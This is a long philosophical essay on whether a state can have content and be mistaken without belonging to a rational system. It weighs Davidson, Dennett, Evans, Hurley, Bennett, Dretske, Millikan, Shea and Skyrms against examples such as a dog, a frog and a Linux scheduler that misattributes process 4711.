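Stich quotes a remark by Dennett that suggests how he would reply. Dennett admits that chess players predict each other's lapses, as when someone says, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen". But he thinks that if anyone gave such hypotheses rigorous support, they would turn into predictions from the design stance. It isn't clear why they should, since however much evidence we collect about Ann's brother, the hypothesis is still about what he believes about the weather.

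We may not even need a special constraint. Scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data, and they choose between them by simplicity and predictive power. These standards count against the interpretation on which the man under the tree wants to get wet and irrationally stays put. That interpretation fits what he has done, but it doesn't let us predict what he will do if the rain gets heavier or a friend offers him an umbrella. Quine's linguist can use the same standards. If the speakers accept "*p* ka *q*" when they accept only *p*, we could say that "ka" means "and" and that they are being irrational, but we couldn't then predict which other sentences they would accept. If we translate "ka" as "or", we can make a prediction for every sentence of this form.

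If this is right, interpreters usually conclude that people are rational because that theory usually predicts best, and they can drop it when a theory of some particular irrationality predicts better. Physicists discovered that there are negatively charged particles without needing a rule that every theory must include them. We might have discovered that believers are rational in the same way, and a discovery about the believers we have met so far doesn't show that every state with content must belong to a rational system.

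A defender can answer that the link is part of what we mean by the words. If someone supposedly intends to leave the room but stays put, with nothing stopping them and no change of mind, we would doubt that they had the intention. This answer is plausible for intentions and perhaps for beliefs, but much less so for records, since nobody thinks that a record of a process's running time must, by definition, belong to something that acts sensibly.

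### Beliefs, records and thermostats

Both arguments are about beliefs and desires. The man under the tree is hard to interpret because beliefs lead to actions only in combination with desires, and we see only the actions. But someone studying the scheduler can interpret the charged time without guessing at a hidden goal, because the code shows that a clock drives it and which routines use it.

Some indeterminacy remains, as it did for the animal that throws apples, but assuming rationality may not remove it. Stich asks whether a frog ought to believe, when a fly passes, that there is an insect on the right, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will land in its mouth if it flicks its tongue. The flick would be sensible given any of these beliefs, so we can't tell which one the frog has by assuming it is rational.

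Dennett had more than beliefs in mind, however. He says the chess computer must possess its information in a stronger sense than the one in which a sheikh who knows no English possesses the information in his copy of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He also says whenever theorists call something in the brain a signal, a message or a command, they take out "a loan of intelligence". They assume that something can read the signal, and they must repay the loan by explaining how that reader works without assuming any intelligence in it.

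This is good advice for theorists, but it leaves open whether the content remains once they have explained the reader without assuming any intelligence. We know exactly how the shop's monitor uses its entry "stopped", and there is no intelligence left to explain. If the entry still has content, then content doesn't require a rational reader. If explaining the reader removed the entry's content, then explaining how the brain works would also remove the content of the brain's signals. Dennett could reply that brain signals keep their content because they belong to a person who is rational as a whole. The monitor doesn't belong to a person in that way, so this reply would at least distinguish the two cases.

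Newell can support either side. He places representations at the program level, which the principle of rationality doesn't govern, and says a data structure represents something because of how a whole set of procedures uses it. That seems to allow content without rationality. But he also defines a representation as something that encodes knowledge, and defines knowledge by the principle of rationality.

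Newell's principle requires very little, though. It specifies no mechanism, and he says in a footnote that it isn't meant to address the idea that rational agents can give reasons for what they do. If we describe the monitor as having the goal of keeping the payment program running and knowing that a restart would achieve this, we can use the principle to predict the restart. Newell says that such descriptions can work even for quite simple components, because the designer controls their goals and surroundings.

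In the 1971 paper, Dennett says the chess computer's rationality is "nothing more than optimal design" relative to its goals and constraints. A decent thermostat is at least roughly rational in this sense, so if Dennett keeps to it, he can consistently count a thermostat among the simplest intentional systems, as he later did. If being rational meant reasoning well, the thermostat would be a counterexample to his requirement, because it doesn't reason. But on the 1971 meaning, the scheduler and most other machines that do their jobs well also meet the requirement. Sloman, who looks for rationality in a mechanism's design and not in its behaviour, would have little reason to object to the requirement.

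They would still disagree about whether content depends on an observer. In 1971 Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when predicting from the design or the physics is impractical. The engineer who built a thermostat never needs the stance, though a householder might. If a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategies, the thermostat may be one for the householder but not for the engineer. This dependence on an observer is harmless in a remark about useful ways of talking, but harder to accept in an account of error, because the scheduler makes the process wait too long after the pause whether or not anyone finds it convenient to call the scheduler misinformed.

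To exclude thermostats and schedulers, defenders of the rationality requirement therefore need a stronger notion of rationality than good design, and a reason to think that content depends on rationality in this stronger sense. Davidson's reason is that nothing can have a belief without the concept of being mistaken.

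## The argument that content needs a web of reasons

A dog chases a cat towards an oak tree. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog doesn't notice. It puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. The philosopher Norman Malcolm, who told this story, thought that anyone watching would say the dog believes the cat is up the oak, and would almost surely be right. Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), argues that they would be wrong, because dogs have no beliefs at all. His argument goes roughly like this:

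1. A belief has its content only because of its place among many related beliefs, most of them true and roughly consistent with each other.
2. So anything that has one belief has a great many, and is largely rational.
3. Having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and with it the idea that a belief can be mistaken.
4. Only a creature with language can have that concept.
5. So only a creature with language can have beliefs.

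Davidson says the same about desires, intentions and fears, since they all depend on beliefs. He also defines a rational animal as one that has such states, however confused or badly supported they are. That definition makes it trivial that only rational animals have beliefs, so his substantive claim is that nothing can have just one or two beliefs.

### The oldest tree in sight

Suppose the oak is the oldest tree nearby. Does the dog believe that the cat is in the oldest tree? The same question about a neighbour would have an answer. She might believe that the cat is in the oak but have no idea how old the oak is. Philosophers call reports of belief "opaque" because replacing one description of a thing with another can turn a true report into a false one. Davidson can't see how to apply this test to the dog, so he doubts that we are ascribing a belief to it.

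We could say that the dog thinks, of the oak, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the oak. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of it in some way, perhaps as a tree. To think of something as a tree, the dog would need many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn. No single belief of this kind is essential, but a creature with none of them has no concept of a tree.

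This is a good reason to deny that the dog has *our* belief about the oak, but a weaker reason to deny that it has any belief about it. The dog may sort things into those that cats climb and those that they don't, and English has no word for exactly that distinction. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), adds that inferring language from opacity is a fallacy, because even if beliefs and sentences are both opaque, something other than a sentence might be opaque too.

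The test gives a clearer result for the scheduler. Suppose the payment program, process 4711, is the oldest process on the server. A record that process 4711 is behind its share is then also a record that the oldest process is behind its share, because nothing in the scheduler depends on how anyone describes the process. By Davidson's standard, the record is therefore not a belief. But if the process has had more than its share, the record is wrong under either description. So opacity may be a mark of belief without being necessary for error.

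Davidson's claim about the web of beliefs is harder to answer. He thinks that a thought's logical connections to other thoughts are part of what makes it the thought it is. This is plausible for a belief about trees or debts. The total time the scheduler charges to a process also gets its meaning largely from comparison with other processes' totals. But these connections are not between reasons, because one total is no evidence for another and the scheduler doesn't infer either from the other. So some states may depend on a web of connections for their content without depending on a web of reasons.

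Davidson knows that we explain what dogs and frogs do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that we have no practical alternative. He compares this with an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and concludes that one wants to destroy an aeroplane. The observer may be justified but is wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. An engineer could say the same about the shop's monitor. But nobody built the dog, and Davidson accepts that this makes a difference. To show that the dog has no beliefs, he has to find something that beliefs require and only language can supply.

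### The missing coin

Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket but find none when you empty it. Davidson says you are surprised, and not just startled, only if you notice the contrast between what you believed and what you believe now. This means believing that your earlier belief was false, which requires the concept of belief. He claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being capable of this kind of surprise.

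It seems an animal can lose an expectation without noticing that it had one. A fox that has found eggs in the same nest three days in a row may return on the fourth day, find the nest empty and hunt elsewhere. Davidson would say that the fox's expectation was never a belief, but he can't assume this, because it is what he is trying to show.

Davidson discusses Arthur, an imaginary animal invented by the philosopher Donald Weiss. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. He heats a piece of unfamiliar metal in his fire but can't hammer it out. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson accepts that if Arthur is surprised, he has thoughts about his own beliefs. To maintain that thought requires language, Davidson has to deny that Arthur is surprised, but nothing in the story supports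 that denial.

Roskies thinks the argument depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of belief". She distinguishes several meanings and finds a problem with each:

| Meaning | Evidence | Problem for Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that other people can have false beliefs | Children usually pass the standard tests at about four | Two-year-olds have beliefs without this concept |
| Grasping that things may not be as one takes them to be | Infants and monkeys look longer at unexpected outcomes | They have the concept without language |
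| Crediting others with states that represent things | Some primates act on what a rival can or can't see | They seem to have the concept without language |

Some of the evidence about unexpected outcomes comes from an experiment that the psychologist Karen Wynn published in 1992. Infants as young as five months saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy follow it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy. Some experiments suggest that infants also understand false beliefs, which would undermine Davidson's claim about language even on the most demanding meaning. However, other laboratories have had trouble repeating some of these results. Roskies concludes that the argument seems convincing only when we switch between meanings. Believers may need the concept of belief in an undemanding sense, and the concept may require language in a demanding sense,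 but no single sense makes both claims true.

But the infants' longer looks may show less than Roskies thinks. Suppose the shop's monitor predicted when each time stamp would arrive and logged any that were late. It would be comparing an expectation with the facts and giving priority to the facts, as Roskies says the infants do. If this is enough for the concept of belief, the monitor has the concept, and Davidson's requirement excludes almost nothing. If it isn't enough, the experiment doesn't show that infants have the concept either. The monitor's prediction seems to be wrong when the time stamp is late, whether or not the monitor has any concept of being wrong.

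Davidson doesn't claim to have proved that the concept of belief requires language. He argues that two people who understand each other's speech must have the idea of a shared world that they can disagree about. He would also need to show that there is no other way to get this idea, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." Instead he offers an analogy. Someone bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but not its distance, whereas someone who could move could sight it from two places and triangulate, using the line between them as a baseline. He suggests that language gives two creatures a similar baseline.

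Roskies objects that acting together might do this as well as talking does. She also points out that I can't use another creature as my second sighting unless I already take it to be part of the outside world. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, describes a possible source of objectivity that needs no partner. When an animal turns its head to the right, it expects a stationary object to move to the left of its view. If the object stays in the middle, the animal sees it as moving. By tracking such changes, the animal can distinguish its own movement from movement in the world. This ability falls well short of a concept of truth, but it makes Davidson's failure to think of an alternative a weaker reason to believe there is none.

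In a later essay, *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson says that mice are very good at telling cats from trees, lions and snakes, but that this doesn't give them the concept of a cat. To have the concept, they would have to understand the idea of judging something to be a cat when it isn't. If a mouse runs away from a cat-shaped cushion, Davidson has explained why it can't think "I was wrong about that", but he hasn't shown that it got nothing wrong. He also says that we have words for describing mindless nature and words for describing thought but none for what lies in between, though this lack of words doesn't show that nothing lies there.

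### Taking thoughts apart

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a more exact way in which thoughts depend on other thoughts. According to his generality constraint, published in 1982, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *b* is *F* and that *a* is *G*, for any other thing *b* and property *G* that they can think about. If you can think that Ann is tired and that Bob is late, you can also think that Bob is tired and that Ann is late. On Evans's view, each thought combines two abilities, and the thinker can use either without the other.

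Philosophers disagree about how strict the generality constraint should be, and they use it for different purposes. *The generality of particular thought* argues against a strong version and for a weaker one. *Varieties of the generality constraint* explains that Evans meant it to limit theories of human thought, whereas some later philosophers have used it to decide which creatures have conceptual thought.

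The kernel's records meet the constraint in form. Each pairs a process number with a state, and any number can go with any state. If the kernel can record that 4711 is waiting for the disk and that 4712 is ready to run, it can also record that 4712 is waiting and 4711 is ready. 300 processes and five states allow 1,500 such records. None could represent 4711 as badly written, but the constraint covers only properties the thinker can already think about.

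Few people would conclude that the kernel thinks. A paper form with one box for a name and another for a job has the same structure, so meeting the constraint in form can't be enough for thought. A thinker differs in what it can do with the parts. Linux keeps its waiting processes sorted, which works only because if one process is behind a second, and the second is behind a third, the first is also behind the third. A person who understood this pattern could use it to compare heights, prices or ages, but the kernel's sorting routine doesn't give the scheduler that ability.

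There is a similar disagreement about insects. Carruthers (2012) argues that the well-motivated versions of the constraint support the view that invertebrates have concepts. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues that honeybees don't satisfy it. Quilty-Dunn holds that concepts are just representations of a certain sort and that, in principle, having them requires no particular mental abilities. If so, it may not matter that the kernel can do so little with its records. But if bees and kernels don't satisfy the constraint, that would show only that their states aren't *conceptual*. It wouldn't settle whether a state that can't be broken into parts can still be incorrect.

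### Reasons that work only in some places

Hurley agrees with Davidson that an agent can have reasons only if its states combine flexibly and it can make mistakes, but she denies that this requires language or general concepts. On her view, animals can live on "islands of practical rationality", where they act for reasons that they can't use in other contexts.

A chimpanzee called Sheba may be an example. The psychologist Sarah Boysen let her point at one of two dishes of sweets, then gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining dish to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing at the dish with more sweets, and so got fewer. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, Sheba immediately began to point at the smaller number. When the sweets returned, she went back to pointing at the dish with more.

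Sheba may have understood the rule all along but been unable to stop herself from pointing at the bigger pile, though Hurley thinks a later experiment counts against this. Three of five chimpanzees did as well when choosing between a dish of sweets and a numeral as they did with two numerals, although sweets should be especially hard to resist when the alternative is a numeral. The other two performed at chance, so the evidence is thin. Hurley says her point doesn't depend on the result. The experiments show what it would be *like* for an animal to have a reason in one context and not in another.

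Flexibility also comes in degrees, as experiments with rats show. If pressing a lever stops producing food, rats press it less, but they continue to approach the place where food usually arrives even when approaching makes them lose the food. If they have learned to associate sugar with nausea, they immediately approach that place less, but they keep pressing the lever as often as before until they come across the sugar again. Both behaviours are more flexible than a fixed reflex, but each responds to only some of what the rat has learned.

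If Hurley is right, the web can be much smaller than Davidson thought. But her view makes animals rational within limits, so it doesn't give us a case of content without any rationality. Hurley also holds that a thermostat makes no mistakes, because nothing in it makes its behavior a failure to reach 20 degrees rather than a success at reaching 18. She thinks a system can make mistakes if its control is more complex and flexible and it has functions, which evolution can supply. She admits she has no decisive argument for this, but adds that language and general concepts don't obviously solve the problem either.

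Hurley's account also allows for errors in the parts of an animal. To move its limbs smoothly, an animal may need a mechanism that predicts its upcoming sensory input. If a prediction is inaccurate, the mechanism uses the actual input to correct itself. Hurley calls this a "mistake" only in a local sense, as a technical glitch rather than an error by the animal. But a local mistake may be enough to support the view that content doesn't require rationality, since a prediction has to be about something to be inaccurate.

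### What honeybees would need

Jonathan Bennett approached rationality from the other direction. In *Rationality* (1964) he began with honeybees, which he took not to be rational, and asked what we would have to add to their behaviour to make them so. A bee that has found food comes back to the hive and performs a dance, and other bees then fly to the right place. Dennett, in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, describes the additions. Bennett's imaginary bees have:

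- an act of denial, which a bee performs only when it knows that another bee has broken the rules of the dance;
- dances about danger as well as food, and about the past and future as well as the present;
- parts of dances that they can recombine, so that a bee that can report past food and future danger can also report past danger;
- a way to challenge a denial that rests on a bad reason, because otherwise one irresponsible bee could discredit every dance in an afternoon;
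- dances that make general claims.

By the end, the bees have something like Davidson's web, and their dances can be rearranged much as Evans's constraint requires. But at the start, when someone has removed the food, a bee can deny that it is there only if the dance could already be wrong. This suggests that correctness comes before reasons.

Bennett held that the dances of real bees aren't literally symbols, because symbols depend on conventions and conventions depend on reasons. Dennett thinks this misses an intermediate case. Bees dance *for* a reason, since dancing helps the hive find food, but they don't *have* that reason, because no bee needs to understand it. A bee that sends its hive to an empty field has failed to do what the dance is for, whether or not any bee can recognize the failure.

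Bennett later set a stricter standard for talk of beliefs and desires. Under the "unity condition" he defends in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993), such talk is justified only if it brings together episodes that no single mechanical explanation covers. If a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical, we gain nothing by adding that it wants food, because the chemical explains the waving in every case. But another animal might respond to various smells, sounds and sights by running, swimming, climbing or digging. These episodes have in common only that the animal does something likely to get it food, so we need the idea of getting food to describe the pattern.

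A thermostat and the shop's monitor both fail this test, because one mechanism covers everything each of them does. The scheduler is more complicated, but one rule about charged times and deadlines covers its choices. The way Linux handles a shortage of memory is a better candidate. It may discard copies of files, move data to the disk or, as a last resort, end a process, and these responses have little in common except that they free memory. But much the same signal, a low count of free memory, triggers them all, so even this case satisfies at most half of Bennett's condition.

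Bennett also uses an animal's varied behaviour to decide when it has made a mistake. Suppose it snaps at flies and occasionally at bits of bark. It might take the bark for a fly, or it might only want something small and dark, in which case it makes no error. If it catches flies in several other ways and ignores every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say that it wanted a fly and was mistaken. A vending machine has no other behaviour to examine, and Bennett readily says that it makes no errors.

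This challenges the scheduler more seriously than Davidson's argument does, because it threatens the claim that the records can be wrong as well as the claim that they are beliefs. But it doesn't make reasoning a requirement. Bennett allows that evolution could in theory produce an animal that had completely rigid reactions and never learned anything, yet got food in so many ways that it met his condition. Such an animal would never weigh one thing against another, so any beliefs it had would come from the variety of its reactions rather than from a web of reasons.

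### Content without concepts

When you look at a wall of paint samples, you see many more shades than you have concepts for. Evans held that perceptual experience has *nonconceptual content*, which a state can have even if its owner lacks the concepts needed to describe that content. *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* contrasts this with the conceptual content of judgements. You can see the exact shade of a sample, but you can't judge that the sample is that shade unless you have some way of thinking about the shade.

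A defender of the rationality requirement can accept this and say that experiences have content only in creatures that also have concepts. José Luis Bermúdez argued in *Nonconceptual Content* (1995) that subpersonal states, such as the ones that theories of vision describe, also have nonconceptual content. An early stage of vision might represent a sudden change in brightness at some location, although the person has never heard of such a stage and can't use its results in reasoning. If Bermúdez is right, a state's content doesn't depend on what its owner can understand, and it becomes harder to explain why the owner must be able to understand anything for the state to have content.

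Taylor names the two sides of this division in *Toward a naturalistic theory of rational intentionality*. Adult humans have "Type II" intentionality, which combines rational powers with states that have content. "Type I" is a cruder, "frog-like" kind that can exist without rational powers. Taylor regards it as genuine intentionality and asks how much of the rational kind could be built out of it. The distinction lets someone accept most of what Davidson says about people without denying that frogs have any intentionality, though it doesn't prove that the frog's kind exists.

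The argument from the web therefore supports the rationality requirement for conceptual thought, and perhaps for belief, if believing something means being able to connect it with other beliefs and give it up for a reason. It doesn't support the requirement for all content, because Davidson's premises concern what a creature needs to have concepts and to understand that it could be mistaken, and a state can be incorrect without its owner understanding this. To cover the scheduler's records, Davidson would need another premise, such as that only a web of reasons can determine what a state is about. The web does help to settle whether a person who shouts "fly!" means flies or small dark things. But a frog can't tell us which of these it represents, and the scheduler has too little other behaviour for Bennett's method to work, so if their states have definite contents, something other than reasons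 must determine them.

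## Theories of content that make no use of reasons

At dusk, Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her mental state were about whatever causes it, it would be about cats or small foxes, and she would have made no mistake. No other error would be possible either, because whatever caused a state would be part of its content. A theory of content that makes no use of reasons therefore needs another way to distinguish the causes a state is about from the causes that produce errors.

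Most philosophers who try to explain content without reasons use functions. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, so a biologist can say that it is malfunctioning without implying that it had a reason to do anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories that explain incorrect states this way "teleological" and says their defenders treat functions as plain facts, not as claims about what ought to happen. Dretske, Millikan and Nicholas Shea all defend such theories but disagree about which facts determine content.

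### States that get a job because of what they indicate

For Dretske, one state indicates another if, given the right background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. Indication can't be mistaken, because a state that occurs without the other doesn't indicate it. To allow for error, Dretske says that a state *represents* what it has the *function* of indicating, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

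In his later work, this function comes from learning. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing a lever, but only while a lamp is on. Some state of the rat's brain already occurs whenever the lamp is on. As the rat collects rewards, this state begins to cause pressing because it indicates that the lamp is on. If a flash of sunlight later produces the same state while the lamp is off, the state is wrong, and the rat presses the lever but gets no food. None of this requires the rat to weigh reasons.

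Without learning, it is harder to say what the function is. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate mud without oxygen. But perhaps their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case they worked correctly. Bogdan would say that the magnets carry information *from* the field, because the field turns them, but that only a function can make this information *about* anything. Since we can describe the function either way, Dretske concluded in 1986 that the bacteria are not a clear case of error.

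He thought a creature's state would more plausibly have definite content if the creature could learn any number of new signs of the same thing. A rat might learn to recognize the lamp by its hum or warmth, so there would be no fixed list of signs that its state could be about instead of the lamp. Other philosophers dispute whether this works. The proposal also seems to deny definite content to any perception an animal is born with, and it makes bacteria a much less convincing counterexample to the rationality requirement than they first appeared.

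### What must be true for the users to succeed

When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. On Millikan's theory, the splash means whatever has to be true for the dive to serve the function it was selected for. Diving helped the beavers' ancestors when danger was nearby, which is why beavers still dive. So the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. If there is none, the splash is false and the divers have wasted some energy.

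On this theory, a signal doesn't need to be reliable to mean something. Suppose a predator is present for only one splash in ten. The splash still means danger, because only the useful dives explain the habit. The same reasoning applies to the walker who jumps away from a curved stick. Jumping benefited the walker's ancestors only when there was a snake, so the alarm means *snake* and not *possible snake*. The alarm is therefore wrong most of the time, but still useful.

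Millikan's theory also applies inside a single animal, where one part produces a state and another part uses it. The standard example is a frog catching flies. When something small and dark moves across the frog's view, a cell in its retina fires and the tongue shoots out to the matching place. This works well for flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet on the end of a fine wire, which raises the question of whether it has made a mistake.

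According to Millikan, a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food. The tongue mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and it can do that in the usual way only if there is food where the tongue lands. The state that triggers the tongue therefore means *frog food there*, which is false when the target is a pellet.

Karen Neander looks at how the frog produces the state instead of how the frog uses it. A frog's eye has never been sensitive to nutrition, so natural selection can't have favoured it for responding to it. Selection favoured eyes that respond to small, dark, moving things, because these were often food. On Neander's theory the state means *something small, dark and moving there*, and the frog is right about the pellet. It can still be wrong about other things, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, snap at an experimenter's hand or even their own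 limbs.

Fodor argued that if all the small dark things in a frog's pond were flies, we couldn't use natural selection to determine whether the frog represents flies or small dark things. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that flies fed frogs because they were nutritious, not because they were black. This is a good answer about feeding, but the flies' blackness did help cause the frog's eye to respond. The two properties mattered at different stages, so Millikan and Neander can agree about everything that happened to frogs in the past and still disagree about what a frog represents when it sees a pellet.

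Neander also objected that Millikan's contents are too specific. A frog doesn't benefit much from an infected fly, or from a healthy one if a crow is standing nearby, so Millikan's view seems to imply that the content is *uninfected food with no crow about*. Millikan replies that the content could include infections and crows only if the frog's visual system could pick up signs of them. That seems right, but it makes content depend partly on what the eye can detect, which brings Millikan closer to Neander.

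### Relations that a system exploits

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines what a system achieves with how it achieves it. First he defines a *task function*. This is an outcome that a system produces robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. It must also be an outcome that past success has stabilized. That can happen through evolution, through learning from feedback or, in an organism, because the outcome has helped it to stay alive. (Shea also counts outcomes that a designer intended, but he sets these aside when explaining where content originally comes from.)

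Then he asks what inside the system explains its success. His simplest example is a device that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. It has four internal quantities:

- *r*, which varies with the device's position
- *t*, which varies with the position of the power source
- *δ* = *t* − *r*, which varies with the device's distance from the power source
- *a*, which depends on *δ* and sets how fast the device moves, so that it stops when *δ* is zero

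Suppose the power source is at 80 centimetres and the device is at 30. Then *δ* is 50 and the device moves forward until it reaches 80. Now suppose a fault makes *r* 20 too high. When the device reaches 60, *r* is 80 and *δ* is zero, so it stops 20 centimetres short and its battery runs down. Shea explains the success and the failure by saying that *r* represented the device's position correctly in the first case and misrepresented it in the second. The device hasn't considered where to go in either case.

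The relation between *r* and the device's position is a correlation. In Shea's definition, one state carries correlational information about another if it changes the other's probability, and a system can exploit this information if the change has the same underlying cause from case to case. This definition is very broad. If there is a lamp at one end of the bench, *r* also correlates with how bright the light is. But position directly explains why the device reaches the power source, while brightness explains it only if we add that brightness varies with position. Shea takes the content of *r* from the correlation that gives the direct explanation, which here is the correlation with position.

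Shea treats the frog in the same way. Suppose that when the cell fires there is a small dark thing 99% of the time and a fly 90% of the time. The correlation with small dark things is stronger, but it explains how frogs get fed only if we add that such things are usually flies. So the cell represents flies, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Shea accepts that this doesn't distinguish *fly* from *flying nutritious object*, and he uses "flyish" to cover both. He thinks it is a mistake to look for more precise content in such a simple mechanism.

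Some critics, including Rescorla, think Shea's conditions are too easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't produce that outcome robustly, but it would barely qualify if it also responded to light. It's odd that a second trigger makes so much difference. Others doubt that content explains anything in simple mechanisms. Knoll (2015) argues in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* that content has no explanatory role in highly encapsulated processes. This objection differs from the claim that nothing determines what the content is.

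The recharging device also poses a small problem, because Shea's definition counts staying in existence only for organisms. He avoids this with another version, in which *t* changes at random at first, so the device keeps stopping in different places. When it happens to stop at the power source, the charge fixes *t* at its current value, and from then on the device returns there. This version has learned where the power is, so it has a task function even though it isn't alive.

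### Signals between players that don't reason

In 1775, Paul Revere arranged for lanterns in a Boston church to show how the British army was coming, with one lantern meaning by land and two meaning by sea. David Lewis used this example in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals get their meanings. Revere and the man with the lanterns each follow the code because they expect the other to follow it. Lewis also required common knowledge, which means that each man knows the other is rational and will follow the code, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Bennett had a similar reason for denying that the dances of bees are symbols.

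In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms kept Lewis's game but replaced the rational players, who act for reasons, with ones that only repeat what has worked. In the simplest version, the world is in state 1 or state 2. A sender observes the state and sends signal A or signal B. A receiver observes only the signal and performs act 1 or act 2. Both players win if the act matches the state, and otherwise both lose.

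The sender and receiver choose by drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. After a win, each player puts back the ball they drew and adds another of the same kind. After a loss, they only put the balls back.

The chance of winning the first round is one half. Suppose the state is 2, the sender draws A, and the receiver draws act 2. They have won, so the sender's urn for state 2 now holds two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A holds two balls for act 2 and one for act 1. Their chances in the next round are:

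- if the state is 2: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18, or about 0.61
- if the state is 1: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 0.42

The average is about 0.514, so one lucky win has made them very slightly better at communicating.

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that such gains add up. With probability 1, the proportion of wins approaches 100% as the game continues. The players reach one of the two perfect codes, each with probability one half. This wasn't obvious, because the players might have got stuck in "babbling", where the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. The proof applies to a game with two equally likely random states, two signals and two acts. Starting with different numbers of balls changes the odds between the two codes, but the players still succeed. The theorem describes only the limit, so it doesn't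 establish how long the players will take.

The result doesn't extend to larger games. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that with more states and signals the players can settle on a poor code. With three of each, for example, they might use A for both state 1 and state 2, and use B and C interchangeably for state 3. They then win every time in state 3 but only half the time in the other two, or two rounds in three overall. Players who could reason could see the problem and agree on a better code.

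The urns nevertheless show that a shared code can arise without common knowledge or reasons. As *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) says of the same model, the meanings of the signals are arbitrary at the start, and either perfect code would work. Only the history of wins determines which state A goes with.

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probability of each state. Suppose that both states have a probability of 0.5, and that after some learning the probability of state 1 given signal A is 0.9. Then A carries:

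- log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, in favour of state 1
- log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits, for state 2
- (0.9 × 0.85) + (0.1 × −2.32), or about 0.53 bits, on average

Shannon's measure would give only the average. The separate figures also show which state the signal favours, so they come closer to content.

But these probabilities don't determine when the signal is false. When A is sent, the state is 2 one time in ten. Skyrms calls this misinformation, because A has raised the probability of a state that doesn't obtain. Yet the probability of 0.1 for state 2 was accurate, and this was one of the times when state 2 occurred. Shea looks at the payoffs instead. The receiver usually responds to A with act 1, which wins only in state 1, and those wins explain why the players kept using A. So A is correct in state 1 and incorrect in state 2. The payoffs have the same role as the dives that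 saved beavers' lives.

We could also read A as a command to perform act 1. Nothing in the game settles which reading is right, because each state has exactly one right act. We had the same problem with the animal that did nothing with its apple state except eat, and the solution is the same. If a receiver used A in several different ways, depending on what else was going on, we would have more reason to think that A describes the state.

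### Whether the past matters

Millikan's functions depend on past selection. Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that such theories are controversial because they imply that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. In the best-known test case, from Davidson, particles in a swamp happen to form an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends and talks philosophy, but he has no history of selection, so on Millikan's theory he has no thoughts.

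Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan and Neander reply that our intuitions are a poor guide to such cases. In 1700, people could easily imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there couldn't have been any. Similarly, we may be able to imagine a Swampman with thoughts even though such a thing is impossible.

The historical view seems odder when we apply it to machines. Suppose a disk fault happens to turn a file into an exact copy of Linux's scheduler. The copy keeps a running total for each process, and if the server pauses, the copy makes a process wait too long. An engineer would find and fix this bug the same way as in the original. But on the historical view, only the original's total was wrong, because the copy's identical total wasn't about the process.

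Sloman and the philosopher R. A. Young think present dispositions are enough. Sloman defines a part's functions as what it tends to do for a system in a given context, so the two schedulers have the same functions.

Shea has two objections to leaving out history. First, almost anything would be useful in some circumstances, so there would be far too many functions. A cough might frighten off a burglar, but that isn't what coughing is for. Sloman can answer that functions are relative to a context, but then he has to say which context counts. The natural choice is the one in which the thing has worked so far, but that is a fact about the past. Second, a future benefit can't explain why a system does something now. This matters for explaining why the system has a certain part, but it matters less to Sloman, who mainly wants to know how the system works.

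Shea's own view requires only a little history for content. Suppose an accident creates the recharging device, and another accident then makes it stop somewhere new. At first, nothing makes this a failure rather than just a change in behavior. Once the device has recharged itself a few times and learned from it, there is a place it is supposed to reach. Swampman would likewise begin to have contentful states soon after he started interacting with the world. But the accidental scheduler never would, because it doesn't evolve or learn and isn't an organism. By Shea's definition, it could run a busy server for ten years without acquiring any function. I think this counts against the definition, because the scheduler's totals would have guided it successfully all that time.

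### Who is right about process 4711

The shop's monitor stopped the nightly backup because the kernel had reused 4711, the number in the payment program's file, for the backup. One way to compare these theories is to ask whether each counts the number in the file as wrong.

| Theory | What the number is about | Whether it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The payment process, or only the process that wrote the file | Unsettled |
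| Millikan | For the monitor, the payment process | Yes |
| Shea | The payment process, because the programmer intended this | Yes |
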